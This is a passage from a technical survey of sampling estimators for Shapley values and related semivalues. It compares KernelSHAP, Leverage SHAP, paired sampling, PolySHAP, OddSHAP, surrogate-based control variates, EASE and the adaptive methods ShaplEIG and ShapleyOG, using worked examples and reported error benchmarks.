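Step 3 weights all sampled coalitions equally because they were sampled according to the weights k_s. With any other sampling distribution, each coalition's weight is k_s divided by its probability of selection.

The four coalitions sampled in the previous section, {1, 2}, {3}, {1} and {2, 3}, give the estimates 21, 6 and 9, with a relative error of 0.22. SHAP-IQ's estimates from the same coalitions have a relative error of 0.33.

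KernelSHAP uses its sample to estimate both how much worth is associated with each player and how often players appear together. The co-occurrence weights don't depend on the game and have a simple closed form, so in 2021 Covert and Lee proposed an unbiased KernelSHAP that uses the exact weights and estimates only the worths. Li and Yu point out that for the Shapley value this is the same estimator as SHAP-IQ.

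In Covert and Lee's tests, the unbiased version of KernelSHAP gave worse estimates than the original. The original uses the frequencies in the actual sample, which corrects for the sample's imbalances. If players don't interact, for instance, KernelSHAP is exact as soon as the sampled coalitions determine the n numbers being fitted, while the unbiased version still has sampling error. More generally, *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* proves that with a large sample, the error of a least-squares estimate depends only on the part of U that the fitted function doesn't capture. For KernelSHAP, a sample of order n · (log n)⁴ is large enough.

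Solving the regression requires storing an n × n matrix. For 100,000 players, this takes 80 gigabytes at eight bytes per number, whereas the unbiased version stores one total per player.

### How often to draw each size

KernelSHAP's sampling law copies the regression weights, which is convenient but not necessarily best. Researchers have proposed two alternatives. One draws all sizes equally often. The other is the geometric mean of the first two, proportional to 1/√(s(n−s)), which is also the law that the previous section derived for the Shapley value by minimizing D. For ten players, the probability of each size is:

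| Sampling law | Size 1 or 9 | 2 or 8 | 3 or 7 | 4 or 6 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/(s(n−s)), as in KernelSHAP | 0.196 | 0.110 | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.071 |
| All sizes equally often | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 1/√(s(n−s)) | 0.151 | 0.113 | 0.099 | 0.092 | 0.090 |

For unbiased estimators, D allows a direct comparison of the sampling laws. With the Shapley value's size weights, it simplifies to the sum of 1/(q_s · s(n−s)) over sizes s from 1 to n − 1. KernelSHAP's law and the uniform law then give the same D, which is 5.1 for 10 players, 10.3 for 100 and 15.0 for 1,000. The geometric mean of the two laws gives 4.9, 8.1 and 9.3. It reduces the required budget negligibly for 10 players, by about a fifth for 100 and by almost two fifths for 1,000.

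The proven query complexities agree with this. Chen, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values*, analyzed KernelSHAP and related estimators together, for sampling with and without replacement, and gave the first guarantees for KernelSHAP. Their bound for the unbiased version with the geometric-mean law is of order n/(ε²δ), which Li and colleagues improved to (n/ε²) · log(1/δ). Earlier proofs bounded each player's error separately and added up n failure probabilities, which puts a factor of log n into the bound. Li and colleagues avoid this factor by bounding the length of the whole error vector at once. With the same method, the bounds for the other two laws have an extra factor of log n.

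These bounds assume that the range of U stays fixed as n grows. Chen and colleagues constructed a game whose worths grow in proportion to n, in which the geometric-mean law does worse than uniform sizes by a factor of √n. No law is best for every game, and judging by D, there is little reason to prefer any of the three with fewer than about 100 players.

### Leverage scores and their guarantee

Statisticians who solve a regression on a sample of its rows often pick the rows according to their leverage scores, which measure how strongly each row can influence the fit. Computing these scores normally requires the whole matrix, which here has 2^n − 2 rows. However, Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that the leverage score of a coalition of size s is exactly 1/C(n,s). Sampling by leverage scores therefore means drawing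 a size uniformly at random, then drawing a coalition uniformly from those of that size.

Their estimator, Leverage SHAP, also samples complementary pairs and never evaluates a coalition twice. With ten players and 200 evaluations, it evaluates all ten coalitions of size 1, all ten of size 9, and about 25 of each size in between. KernelSHAP with replacement would draw coalitions of size 1 about 39 times, although only ten exist.

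Musco and Witter prove that a sample of order n · log(n/δ) + n/(εδ) is enough for the following guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, the weighted sum of squared errors over all coalitions is at most 1 + ε times its minimum. This can be translated into the error of the values, because for any estimate with the right total,

(weighted sum of squared errors) = (its minimum) + ‖φ̂ − φ‖²/n.

In the example, the minimum is 70 and the estimate (21, 6, 9) gives 78. The excess of 8 is the estimate's squared distance from the true values, 24, divided by n = 3. Under the guarantee, the squared distance is therefore at most n · ε times the minimum.

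The minimum measures how far the game is from being a sum over its members. If it is zero, the estimate is exact, and if the players interact strongly, the guarantee is weak. Musco and Witter define γ as the ratio of the minimum to the part of the worths that the Shapley values explain, and show that the squared relative error is at most ε · γ. In the example, γ is 70/26 ≈ 2.7. In their experiments, errors grew with γ for all the regression methods they tried. Guaranteeing a given relative error for every game is NP-hard.

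Leverage SHAP was tested on eight standard data sets, using predictions of tree models for which the exact Shapley values are known. With ten evaluations per player, the mean squared relative error on the Communities data set was 0.118 for plain KernelSHAP, 0.0231 for the optimized version in the SHAP library, and 0.0139 for Leverage SHAP. On the seven data sets where the budget did not cover every coalition, Leverage SHAP's error was 29 to 92 percent lower than the library version's.

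The sampling law may not account for all of the improvement. The program used in these experiments fixes the number of coalitions of each size in advance, which by itself removes some variance. The proof does not strictly cover this step. Pairing had a much larger effect, since removing it from Leverage SHAP raised the error by a factor of roughly four or more at every sample size, whereas sampling without replacement mattered only for small n.

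### Why complementary pairs help

Paired sampling evaluates the complement of every sampled coalition as well. Any game can be split into an odd part and an even part:

odd part: [U(S) − U(complement of S)]/2; even part: [U(S) + U(complement of S)]/2.

In the example, this gives:

| Coalition | Worth | Worth of its complement | Odd part | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∅ | 0 | 36 | −18 | 18 |
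| 1 | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 18 | −6 | 12 |
| 3 | 0 | 18 | −9 | 9 |

A coalition and its complement have the same even part and opposite odd parts. Player 1's marginal contributions in the even part are −9 to the empty coalition, −3 to {2}, 3 to {3} and 9 to {2, 3}. In the even part, a player's marginal contribution to a coalition is always the negative of its contribution to the coalition of all remaining players. The two contributions have the same weight under any semivalue with m_s = m_(n+1−s), the condition that complement contributions also require, so they cancel. The even part's semivalues are then zero, and only the odd part contributes to the game's semivalues.

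An evaluated pair gives the odd part exactly, so paired sampling amounts to estimating the values of the odd part from half as many draws. Whether this is a good trade depends on the game. For the unbiased estimator with one total per player, Li and colleagues found the exact condition. At the same total number of evaluations, pairing lowers the mean squared error if and only if

n · D · E[U(S) · U(complement of S)] + ‖φ′‖² > 0,

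where the average is over the geometric-mean law, and φ′ again leaves out the terms for the empty and the full coalition. Games whose worth never changes sign always meet the condition. In experiments with games that have both positive and negative worths, pairing sometimes made the estimates worse.

All three sampling laws coincide for three players, so the example allows a simple comparison. The average product of complementary worths is (12 · 6 + 6 · 18 + 0 · 18)/3 = 60, D is 2 and ‖φ′‖² is 78, so pairing helps. But suppose one first subtracts the average worth, 10, from every worth. The average product becomes 60 − 100 = −40, and pairing hurts. These are the mean squared errors, with T counting the evaluations besides the empty and the full coalition:

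| Estimator | Independent coalitions | Complementary pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP | 786/T | 348/T |
| The same after subtracting 10 from every worth | 186/T | 348/T |
| KernelSHAP (for large T) | 420/T | 48/T |

Pairing already cancels any constant in the worths, so subtracting one first does not help. For an estimator that averages worths, subtracting a well-chosen constant can work better than pairing.

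KernelSHAP gains far more from pairing. Its best-fitting numbers overestimate the worth of all six coalitions in the example, by between 4 and 11, because the data sets are worth more together than apart. Most of this error is common to a coalition and its complement. In a paired regression, the sum of the two errors doesn't depend on the v_i, because the v_i of both coalitions add up to the fixed total. Only the difference between the errors affects the fit, and the part they share cancels in that difference.

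### What a paired regression fits without extra terms

A plain regression has one term per player. One can add a term for each pair of players, which contributes only when both are present. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026) proved in *PolySHAP* that KernelSHAP with paired sampling, which draws each coalition together with its complement, gives exactly the same Shapley estimates as a regression with all pairwise terms, provided that the sample is large enough to determine the larger regression.

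For example, without the 12 points that the three data sets gain only when all are together, the full set is worth 24. The only interaction left is the 6 points that data sets 1 and 3 gain together, and the Shapley values are 15, 6 and 3. KernelSHAP gives exactly these values with the complementary pairs {1, 2}, {3} and {1}, {2, 3}. With the coalitions {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, where {1} and {2} lack their complements, it gives 13.2, 7.2 and 3.6.

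Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026) extended the result to all orders in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*. If a paired regression already has all terms up to groups of three players, adding the terms for groups of four doesn't change the Shapley estimates, and the same holds for adding groups of six after five. The terms of each new even order affect only the fit to the even part. A richer paired regression can therefore improve the estimates only if it includes interactions between at least three players.

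### Adding interactions between three or more players

PolySHAP is a regression of this richer kind. The user chooses a list of groups of players, and the regression fits one coefficient for each player and one for each group. A group's coefficient is added only for coalitions that contain the whole group. The fitted function is a sum of unanimity games, so its Shapley values have the closed form given earlier. PolySHAP uses the same weights k_s as KernelSHAP. With these weights, the function that best fits U over all coalitions has the same Shapley values as U, even if the fit is poor. The estimates are therefore exact when the budget covers all 2^n coalitions, whichever groups the user chose.

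The number of terms limits the method. With all groups of up to three players, the regression has 469 terms for 14 players, 4,525 for 30 and 171,801 for 101. It needs more evaluations than terms, and the time to solve it grows with the square of the number of terms. If there are too many terms, one can include only some of the groups.

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco tested PolySHAP with up to 20,000 evaluations on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, where each player is a feature of a prediction. With unpaired sampling, each additional order of interaction reduced the error. With paired sampling, the gains began at three-player groups, as the theory predicts. The version with all three-player groups had the lowest error on five of the data sets, which had between 8 and 30 players, and including only half of these groups still reduced the error substantially. With 60 players or more, the budget allowed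 only a few groups, and the improvement over KernelSHAP was modest.

The odd estimator, OddSHAP, goes further by leaving out the even part entirely and choosing its groups from the data. It replaces the group terms with Fourier terms. The term for a group G is 1 if the coalition contains an even number of the members of G, and −1 if it contains an odd number. If G has an odd number of members, the term changes sign when one switches to the complement, so it belongs to the odd part. If G has an even number of members, the term belongs to the even part and has no effect on the Shapley values. (The usual group terms in PolySHAP mix the two parts.) The procedure is:

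1. Draw and evaluate complementary pairs of coalitions, with all sizes equally likely.
2. Fit a model made of decision trees to the sampled worths, and pick from it the odd-sized groups with the largest Fourier coefficients. Together with the n single players, they make up one term for every ten evaluations.
3. Solve the constrained regression with these terms on the odd parts, which takes only one row per pair. The Shapley value of player i is −2 times the sum of the coefficients of the groups that contain i, each divided by the size of its group.

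With fewer than ten evaluations per player, the method cannot include all the single-player terms, so it returns the exact Shapley values of the tree model instead.

Fumagalli and colleagues compared OddSHAP with ten other methods on eight games, using about 100 evaluations per player for most of them. The next table shows the average mean squared error, in units of 0.00001, for five of the games. The first and third games come from explaining the predictions of neural networks, and the others from explaining the predictions of tree models. The RegressionMSR method subtracts a fitted tree model from U.

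| Method | DistilBERT (14 players) | Estate (15) | ViT16 (16) | Cancer (30) | NHANES (79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 530 | 12 | 11 | 350 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 34 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 |
| PolySHAP, groups of up to three | 8.0 | 0.032 | 3.8 | 4.0 | not run |
| RegressionMSR | 3.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 0.051 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 |

OddSHAP had the best average rank over the eight games, 1.5, ahead of RegressionMSR at 2.6. On the five tree models with 30 or more players, OddSHAP's error was about 1/16 to 1/4 of Leverage SHAP's. On the two neural networks, it was slightly worse than RegressionMSR. Six of the eight games come from tree models, which favors methods that use trees to find the important groups, so the neural network results may be a better guide to performance on other games.

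A design that evaluates a fixed set of coalitions, whose number grows with n², did even better on some of the tree models. It assumes that groups of five or more players never interact. Its error was less than a sixth of OddSHAP's on Cancer but about 35 times OddSHAP's on DistilBERT, since interactions of that size do matter in neural networks.

The number of extra terms also matters. With 10,000 evaluations, using one extra term per ten evaluations cut the error by a factor of at least 6 compared with no interactions, and by a factor of 62 on Cancer. Adding many more terms made the estimates worse again because the regression overfit the sample. For DistilBERT, 10,000 evaluations already cover 61 percent of all coalitions, so the gain there is weak evidence about small budgets.

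Because the number of terms rises with the budget, the time to solve the regression grows with the cube of the budget. With ten times as many evaluations, solving it takes about a thousand times as long. For large budgets, Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of terms. They also note that pairing is not guaranteed to help, because it halves the number of independent rows in the regression, which increases the variance. In their comparison at 10,000 evaluations, however, paired sampling was more accurate than unpaired sampling on every game.

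## Subtracting a surrogate and choosing coalitions adaptively

Subtracting 10 from every worth in the game with three data sets cut the error of unbiased KernelSHAP by about three quarters. The same step works with any function h whose semivalues are easy to compute. Because semivalues are linear,

φ(U) = φ(h) + φ(U − h).

The first term needs no utility evaluations, so we only need sampling to estimate the second. The function h is a surrogate for U, and statisticians call this use of it a control variate. If h is close to U, the differences U(S) − h(S) are small, and so is the sampling error. A bad surrogate doesn't change the average of the estimates, because the second term corrects for the errors in h, but it can make the sampling error larger than it would be with no surrogate.

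### What to subtract

Suppose the sample is {1}, {2}, {3} and {1, 2}, with worths 12, 6, 0 and 18. The estimator with one running total per player gives each player 12, which is a third of U(all players) − U(∅), plus the average of U(S) · z_i(S) over the sample. The factors z_i(S) are the same as for SHAP-IQ in this game. If S is a single player, the factor is 2 for that player and −1 for the others. If S is a pair, it is 1 for each member and −2 for the other player. The estimates are 21, 16.5 and −1.5, with a relative error of 0.48. Subtracting 10 from each sampled worth gives 2, −4, −10 and 8. The estimates are then 18.5, 14 and 3.5, with a relative error of 0.24.

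The difference arises because a player's factors in a sample need not add up to 0. Data set 3's factors are −1, −1, 2 and −2, which add up to −2, so any positive constant in the worths lowers its estimate. Over all six coalitions that the estimator can draw, each player's factors do add up to 0, so subtracting the constant removes the scatter it causes without changing the expected estimate.

With the best sampling law, the mean squared error is (n · D* · M − ‖φ′‖²)/T, as before, except that M is now the average of [U(S) − h(S)]² and φ′ belongs to the game U − h. In the example, n · D* is 6. Several surrogates then give these errors, with T again counting the evaluations besides the empty and the full coalition:

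| What is subtracted from U(S) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 786/T |
| 10 | 186/T |
| 12 for each member | 498/T |
| 6 from single players, 14 from pairs | 90/T |
| 19, 10 and 7 for members 1, 2 and 3 | 420/T |
| 15, 6 and 3 for members 1, 2 and 3, minus 2 overall | 12/T |

The third and fourth rows are possible because, as Li and colleagues prove, any function of coalition size cancels on average when the target is the Shapley value. Unbiased KernelSHAP often includes the third row's version, which subtracts an equal share of the total gain for each member. This would remove everything if a coalition's worth were proportional to its size, but here the last data set to join adds more than the others, and a constant does better.

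The surrogate in the fifth row uses the true Shapley values as coefficients, but it does worse than subtracting 10 because it overestimates the utility of all six coalitions. The surrogate in the last row has the wrong Shapley values, but its error is at most 2 on every coalition. How much a surrogate reduces variance depends on how well it fits the sampled coalitions.

### Estimating the best constant while sampling

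The best constant is the mean worth under the sampling law. Nobody knows it in advance, but the estimator draws its coalitions from that same law, so the average of the sampled worths estimates it at no extra cost. Adalina, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Evaluate the empty and the full coalition, and compute the best sampling law, the one from OFA, for sizes 1 to n − 1.
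2. Draw a size s from this law, then a coalition S uniformly from those of size s, and evaluate U(S).
3. Update three running averages: a, the average of U(S) · z(S); v, the average of z(S); and γ, the average of U(S).
4. After T draws, return φ̂_i = a_i − γ · v_i + m_n · [U(all players) − γ] − m_1 · [U(∅) − γ].

Both a and v have one entry per player, so the algorithm stores 2n + 1 numbers. The average v measures how unbalanced the sample is, and the algorithm subtracts γ times v. In the sample above, γ is 9 and v is (0.25, 0.25, −0.5), so the estimates are 18.75, 14.25 and 3, nearly as good as with the constant 10.

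For semivalues with m_1 = m_n, such as the Shapley and Banzhaf values, Li and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most

(n · D* · Var U(S) − ‖φ′‖²)/T + 6 · n · D* · u² / (T(T−1)),

where u is the largest absolute worth. The first term is the error with the best constant. The second is the price of having to estimate that constant, and it shrinks like 1/T². The number of evaluations that guarantees an (ε, δ)-approximation is still of order (n/ε²) · log(1/δ).

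The second term is loose. In the example with T = 4, it is 3,888, but an exact formula from one of the proofs gives a total error of 47.1. The error is 46.5 with the best constant and 196.5 with no constant. The estimate is slightly biased because its sampled part is, on average, 1 − 1/T times the correct value.

For other semivalues, such as Beta(4,1), the factors z_i(S) do not average to zero over sizes 1 to n − 1. The variant Adalina-All corrects this by also drawing the empty and full coalitions. With paired sampling, complementary pairs make v exactly zero, so Adalina subtracts nothing, and one should instead run it on the odd part of the game with half as many draws. Adalina also does not remove what a function of coalition size could, which may be why unbiased KernelSHAP was sometimes much more accurate for the Shapley value in Li and colleagues' experiments.

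### Fitting a regression or a tree model as the surrogate

A constant is the simplest surrogate. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Teal Witter, Yurong Liu and Christopher Musco fit a linear function or an ensemble of decision trees to the sampled worths. Their method, Regression MSR, computes the values of the fitted function h exactly and adds the estimate for U − h:

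φ̂_i = φ_i(h) + (1/T) · Σ [U(S_j) − h(S_j)] · z_i(S_j).

Here the sampling pool includes the empty and full coalitions, so z_i covers them too. Subtracting a surrogate requires a fast exact algorithm for its semivalues, which makes trees attractive.

The formula is unbiased only if h does not depend on the coalitions in the sum. Suppose we fit an intercept and three coefficients to the four coalitions above. An intercept of 0 and coefficients of 12, 6 and 0 give a perfect fit. All four differences are then zero, so the correction is zero too, although the fitted function is wrong by 6 for {1, 3}. A flexible surrogate can fit its sample this closely and still predict other coalitions badly.

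Cross-fitting avoids the problem. It divides the sample into k parts, fits a surrogate to all but one part, and uses the part left out to estimate the correction. It repeats this for every part and averages the k results. Witter, Liu and Musco use k = 10, so each surrogate is fitted to 90 percent of the sample.

When coalitions are sampled without replacement, the surrogate has never seen the ones left out, and trees make larger errors on those than on the coalitions they were fitted to. Extrapolating these errors to all coalitions would introduce a bias. The program therefore counts the known errors on the training coalitions exactly and extrapolates only to coalitions that are not in the sample.

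Witter, Liu and Musco prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, k² · n/(εδ) evaluations bring the squared error below ε times a weighted sum of the squared differences between U and the worst of the k surrogates. The factor k² makes this guarantee weak for ten parts, since even with ε = 1 and δ = 0.1 it requires 1,000 evaluations per player, while their experiments used 10 to 640.

Cross-fitting is more useful with tree surrogates than with linear ones. Across 112 combinations of data sets and semivalue weights, it gave the lower error in 90 with trees and in 53 with linear surrogates, which is no better than chance. With trees, the error without cross-fitting was typically 1.8 times as large, but fitting one set of trees was 2.6 to 9.9 times as fast as fitting the ten used for cross-fitting. For the Shapley value and a linear surrogate, the correction vanishes without cross-fitting, so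 the method is exactly Leverage SHAP.

The games in these experiments came from explaining single predictions on eight data sets. With fewer than 30 features, the model was a neural network, and exact values came from enumeration. Otherwise, it was a random forest, which is itself an average of trees. The next table shows the mean squared relative error at 40 evaluations per player, in units of 0.00001:

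| Data set | KernelSHAP | Leverage SHAP | Linear surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 157 | 54 | 83 | 1.7 |
| Bike Sharing | 281 | 191 | 220 | 62 |
| Breast Cancer | 230 | 97 | 103 | 31 |
| Independent | 15 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 7.1 |
| NHANES | 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.003 |
| Average of all eight | 88 | 46 | 54 | 14 |

Subtracting a tree surrogate reduced the error of Leverage SHAP by a factor of about 280 on NHANES but only by a tenth on Independent. Both games come from random forests, so using a surrogate of the same type as the model does not guarantee a large reduction.

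The method made a larger difference for other semivalues. On the data sets with at least 30 features, Witter, Liu and Musco estimated 12 Beta Shapley and weighted Banzhaf values, again with 40 evaluations per player. The average squared relative error was 0.06 for the best earlier method, 0.00085 with a linear surrogate and 0.00015 with trees. Subtracting a linear surrogate thus reduced the error by a factor of 70, and using trees instead increased this factor to 390. OFA had an average error of 0.46, probably because so few evaluations leave many of its averages empty.

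In Witter, Liu and Musco's experiments, Regression MSR with trees does worse than KernelSHAP on small samples and better on larger ones. The opposite is true of Proxy SPEX, which fits trees, keeps only the largest Fourier terms and computes the values from those. It beats KernelSHAP up to about five evaluations per player and loses to it at moderate and larger budgets. Even with a larger sample, trees aren't always the better choice, since Regression MSR had about nine times the error of Leverage SHAP on the Cancer game in the OddSHAP comparison in the previous section.

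### One error term for averages and regressions

Many estimators never mention a surrogate, but they behave as if they had one. This is the main result of *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*, which Ziqi Liu, Kiljae Lee, Yuan Zhang and Weijing Tang published in May 2026. Let z_i(S) be the weight of U(S) in player i's value, divided by the probability of drawing S. The error of the estimate for player i is then

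(1/T) · Σ { z_i(S_j) · [U(S_j) − h_i(S_j)] + φ_i(h_i) − φ_i(U) } + remainder.

Each term in the sum has mean zero, and the remainder shrinks faster than the sum as T grows. The mean squared error for all players is therefore close to V/T, where

V = Σ_i Var{ z_i(S) · [U(S) − h_i(S)] }.

V depends only on the sampling law and on the surrogates h_i, which may differ between players. Estimators that look quite different turn out to differ only in these two choices:

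| Estimator | Its surrogate |
|---|---|
| Unbiased KernelSHAP without a subtracted term | zero |
| Wang and Jia's reuse estimator | the mean worth of coalitions with player i, or of those without |
| Stratified SVARM and OFA | the same two means, taken separately for each coalition size |
| KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP | the linear function that fits U best over all coalitions |
| Regression MSR | whatever function the user fits |

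The formula reproduces results from earlier sections. For the Banzhaf value, z_i(S) is 2 or −2, and subtracting the two means leaves a variance of 2(σ₊² + σ₋²), the same as for the reuse estimator. For KernelSHAP in the example, the implied surrogate is the sum of 19, 10 and 7 over the members, and V is 420, matching the earlier figure for large T. KernelSHAP requires its surrogate to match U at the empty and full coalitions. Those two worths are already known exactly, so a surrogate can ignore them and fit the other coalitions more closely, which is how the last surrogate in this section's first table reaches 12/T.

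The approximation is good only if the remainder is small. For averages within groups of coalitions, the bound on the remainder grows with the number of groups and has a second part for the chance that a group gets no draws. Liu, Lee and colleagues show that the budget needs to be of order n · log n for OFA and n · (log n)² for Stratified SVARM and Leverage SHAP. These results omit constants, so they don't show how many evaluations a particular game needs before V/T becomes reliable.

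### Choosing the surrogate and the sampling law together

If V determines the error, one can choose both the surrogate and the sampling law to make V small. Liu, Lee and colleagues do this in a method called EASE, which has two stages:

1. Spend a fifth of the budget on a pilot sample from a fixed law. Fit surrogates to it, find the law that minimizes V for those surrogates, and repeat both steps three times.
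2. Draw the remaining coalitions from the resulting law. Fit surrogates to one half of them, use the other half for the correction, then swap the halves and average. The program also reuses the pilot sample in the final estimate.

The sampling distribution can give different probabilities to different coalition sizes, but all coalitions of the same size are equally likely. If all players share one surrogate h, the best such distribution is proportional to OFA's distribution multiplied by the root mean square of U(S) − h(S) over coalitions of each size. Sizes where the surrogate is accurate therefore get fewer draws.

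EASE also fits its surrogates differently from Regression MSR, which minimizes the plain squared error over the sampled coalitions. EASE fits a separate surrogate for each player and weights each squared error by z_i(S)², so that the fit is best for the coalitions that most affect that player's estimate.

The first experiments used sum-of-unanimity games with 40 players. Each game contained all single players and pairs, plus 1,600 random larger groups. When single players and pairs accounted for a quarter of the variance of the weights, EASE had a lower error than Regression MSR, OFA and PolySHAP at every budget, even though it used the same type of surrogate as each competitor. Its lead over Regression MSR narrowed as that share rose to a half and then three quarters, as one would expect, because a better sampling law helps less when the surrogate already explains most of the game.

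Liu, Lee and colleagues also compared two general-purpose versions with more than a dozen estimators, using 80 to 4,000 evaluations per player. For 40 players, the compact version has 43 terms: an intercept, one term per player and two terms for coalition size. The richer version has a term for each combination of player and size, or 1,600 terms. Both versions had the lowest average errors for the Shapley value, Beta(4,1) and Beta(1,4). For weighted Banzhaf values they were competitive but not always best, because specialized estimators already do well there.

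The richer surrogate generally did better with 40 players, but the compact one did better as the number of players grew to 160 and the budget per player shrank. With 160 players, the richer surrogate has 25,600 terms and the compact one has 163. The same thing happened with trees in Regression MSR. A surrogate needs enough evaluations to estimate its terms, so the number of evaluations per term is a more useful guide than the total budget.

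On six Shapley games from real data, with up to 200 evaluations per player, the compact version had the lowest error over most of the budget range. In two of these games, the players were the 50 US states, and a coalition's value was the accuracy, measured by log loss on Pennsylvania records, of an income model trained on 500 records from each member state. The players in the other games were 16 image patches or 30 to 101 features. The compact version's advantage was clearest in the two state games and the image game. In the others, Regression MSR had nearly as low an error.

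The exact values for the state games are unknown, so the comparison relied on an OFA estimate from 200,000 evaluations, which has some error of its own. EASE added only modest computing time, and evaluating U took most of the total. The comparison left out OddSHAP, and Regression MSR and OddSHAP each beat the other in some earlier tests, so it isn't clear whether EASE would beat OddSHAP.

### Choosing each coalition in the light of earlier ones

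All the methods so far treat coalitions of the same size alike. But if only a few players matter, evaluating two coalitions that differ only in the other players is wasteful. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) chooses coalitions one at a time according to their members.

The surrogate is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats the 2^n unknown worths as jointly normal random variables. Each player j has a factor β_j between 0 and 1, and the correlation between U(S) and U(S′) is the product of β_j over the players who belong to exactly one of the two coalitions, so coalitions with similar members tend to have more strongly correlated worths. For example, if three players have factors 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the correlation between the worths of {1, 2} and {2, 3} is 0.5 · 0.9 = 0.45. If β_j is close to 1, player j's membership hardly affects the worth.

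Given some evaluated coalitions, the model predicts every other worth and says how uncertain each prediction is. Shapley values are weighted sums of worths, so under the model they are jointly normal too, with a mean and a covariance matrix that have closed formulas. The mean is the estimate. The procedure is:

1. Evaluate n + 1 coalitions drawn as in Leverage SHAP.
2. Fit the factors β_j to the worths seen so far.
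3. For up to 1,024 candidate coalitions, calculate how much evaluating each would reduce the uncertainty about all n Shapley values together, as measured by the logarithm of the determinant of their covariance matrix. This is the expected information gain.
4. Evaluate the candidate with the largest gain, and go back to step 2.

For fixed β_j, the gain depends on which coalitions have been evaluated but not on their worths, so the worths affect the choice only through the fitted factors. Without step 2, one could choose all the coalitions before the first evaluation.

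Calculating the gain directly takes time at least proportional to 4^n, which is 4.3 billion for 16 players. Rundel and colleagues use the product form of the correlations to reduce this to order n⁴ + t³, where t is the number of evaluations so far. The method does not correct for U − h, so its estimate can be biased until all 2^n coalitions have been evaluated, when it becomes exact.

Rundel and colleagues tested ShaplEIG on 15 games with 8 to 101 players, using at most 512 evaluations, or about five per player in the largest game. In some games, the players were features, training data or hyperparameters, and each evaluation required training or refitting a model. The other games came from explaining predictions. The baselines were KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP, permutation sampling and Regression MSR with trees, all with paired sampling. In most games, ShaplEIG had a lower error than every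 baseline at every budget, and in the rest its error was never much higher than the best baseline's. Only Regression MSR sometimes had a similar error.

Some of the gain comes from the Gaussian process itself. With coalitions drawn as in Leverage SHAP, it sometimes came close to ShaplEIG, and in the large games it was slightly ahead for the first 100 evaluations. A common alternative, evaluating the coalition whose worth is most uncertain, often did worse than drawing coalitions at random. That rule does not account for how much the evaluation would reveal about the Shapley values.

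ShaplEIG takes a lot of computing time between evaluations. Refitting the factors took up to about 2 minutes per step in games with up to 16 players and up to about 25 minutes in games with around 100, while calculating the gains took less than 30 seconds. Rundel and colleagues therefore refitted less often in the larger games. Even so, the method suits only games where a single evaluation takes a great deal of time or money.

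### Making adaptive selection cheaper

*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, November 2026) removed most of this overhead. Like OddSHAP, it works only with the odd part of the game, evaluating complementary pairs and fitting a Gaussian process to the differences [U(S) − U(complement of S)]/2. The paper proves that, for the same β_j, this gives the same distribution for the Shapley values and the same information gains as the full model with both worths. With half as many observations, the largest matrix has a quarter as many entries, and factoring it is up to eight times as fast.

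ShapleyOG also refits the factors only when the number of evaluations reaches a power of two, and updates the gains with little computation in between. With 101 players, a run of 2,048 evaluations starts from 204 fixed ones and refits the model five times. The last refit comes after the final evaluation, so the worths influence the selection only four times. This reduced accuracy only slightly. Across 15 games, ShapleyOG's error was between 0.53 and 1.48 times that of ShaplEIG, with a geometric mean of 1.03, and it ran 233 to 1,634 times as fast. On the 101-player Crime game, the computing time excluding evaluations fell from 18 hours to less than a minute.

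The remaining slow step is computing the covariance matrix of the Shapley values. ShapleyOG does this by Gauss-Legendre quadrature, which also speeds up exact values for trees. An exact result for n players takes about n/2 points in each of two dimensions, but fewer are enough in practice. In a game with 1,024 players, 8 points gave the same result to machine precision and cut the time for this step from 12 minutes to 14 seconds. The same computation with ShaplEIG's formulas did not finish within 24 hours.

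Rundel and colleagues compared ShapleyOG with six other estimators, among them OddSHAP and Regression MSR, on 15 games with 13 to 111 players and budgets of 256 to 8,192 evaluations. The games came from explaining the predictions of vision and language models, a model for tabular data and boosted trees. ShapleyOG had the lowest average error at every budget. OddSHAP, the strongest competitor, needed up to about twice as many evaluations for the same accuracy. The next table shows the average rank of ShapleyOG among the seven methods, where 1 is best:

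| Game | Players | 256 evaluations | 1,024 | 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Fires | 13 | 3.1 | 3.3 | not run |
| Language model (IMDB) | 14 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| Image model (ResNet18) | 14 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Image model (DINOv2) | 16 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Crime | 101 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MIC | 111 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

ShapleyOG ranked first at every budget in all five games with more than 20 players. None of those games involves explaining a vision or language model, so there is little evidence about large games of that kind. Rundel and colleagues don't know which features of a game caused ShapleyOG to fall behind in some of the smaller ones.

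Whether ShapleyOG's smaller sample saves time overall depends on how long an evaluation takes. Apart from the evaluations, ShapleyOG took under a minute for up to 1,024 evaluations, even with 111 players, and about 15 minutes for 8,192 evaluations in the larger games. If an evaluation takes 0.01 seconds, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG had the lower average error for the same total time. At 0.1 seconds each, 8,192 evaluations take about 14 minutes, so selecting the coalitions still roughly doubles the running time in a large game.

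## Measuring convergence by the area under the error curve

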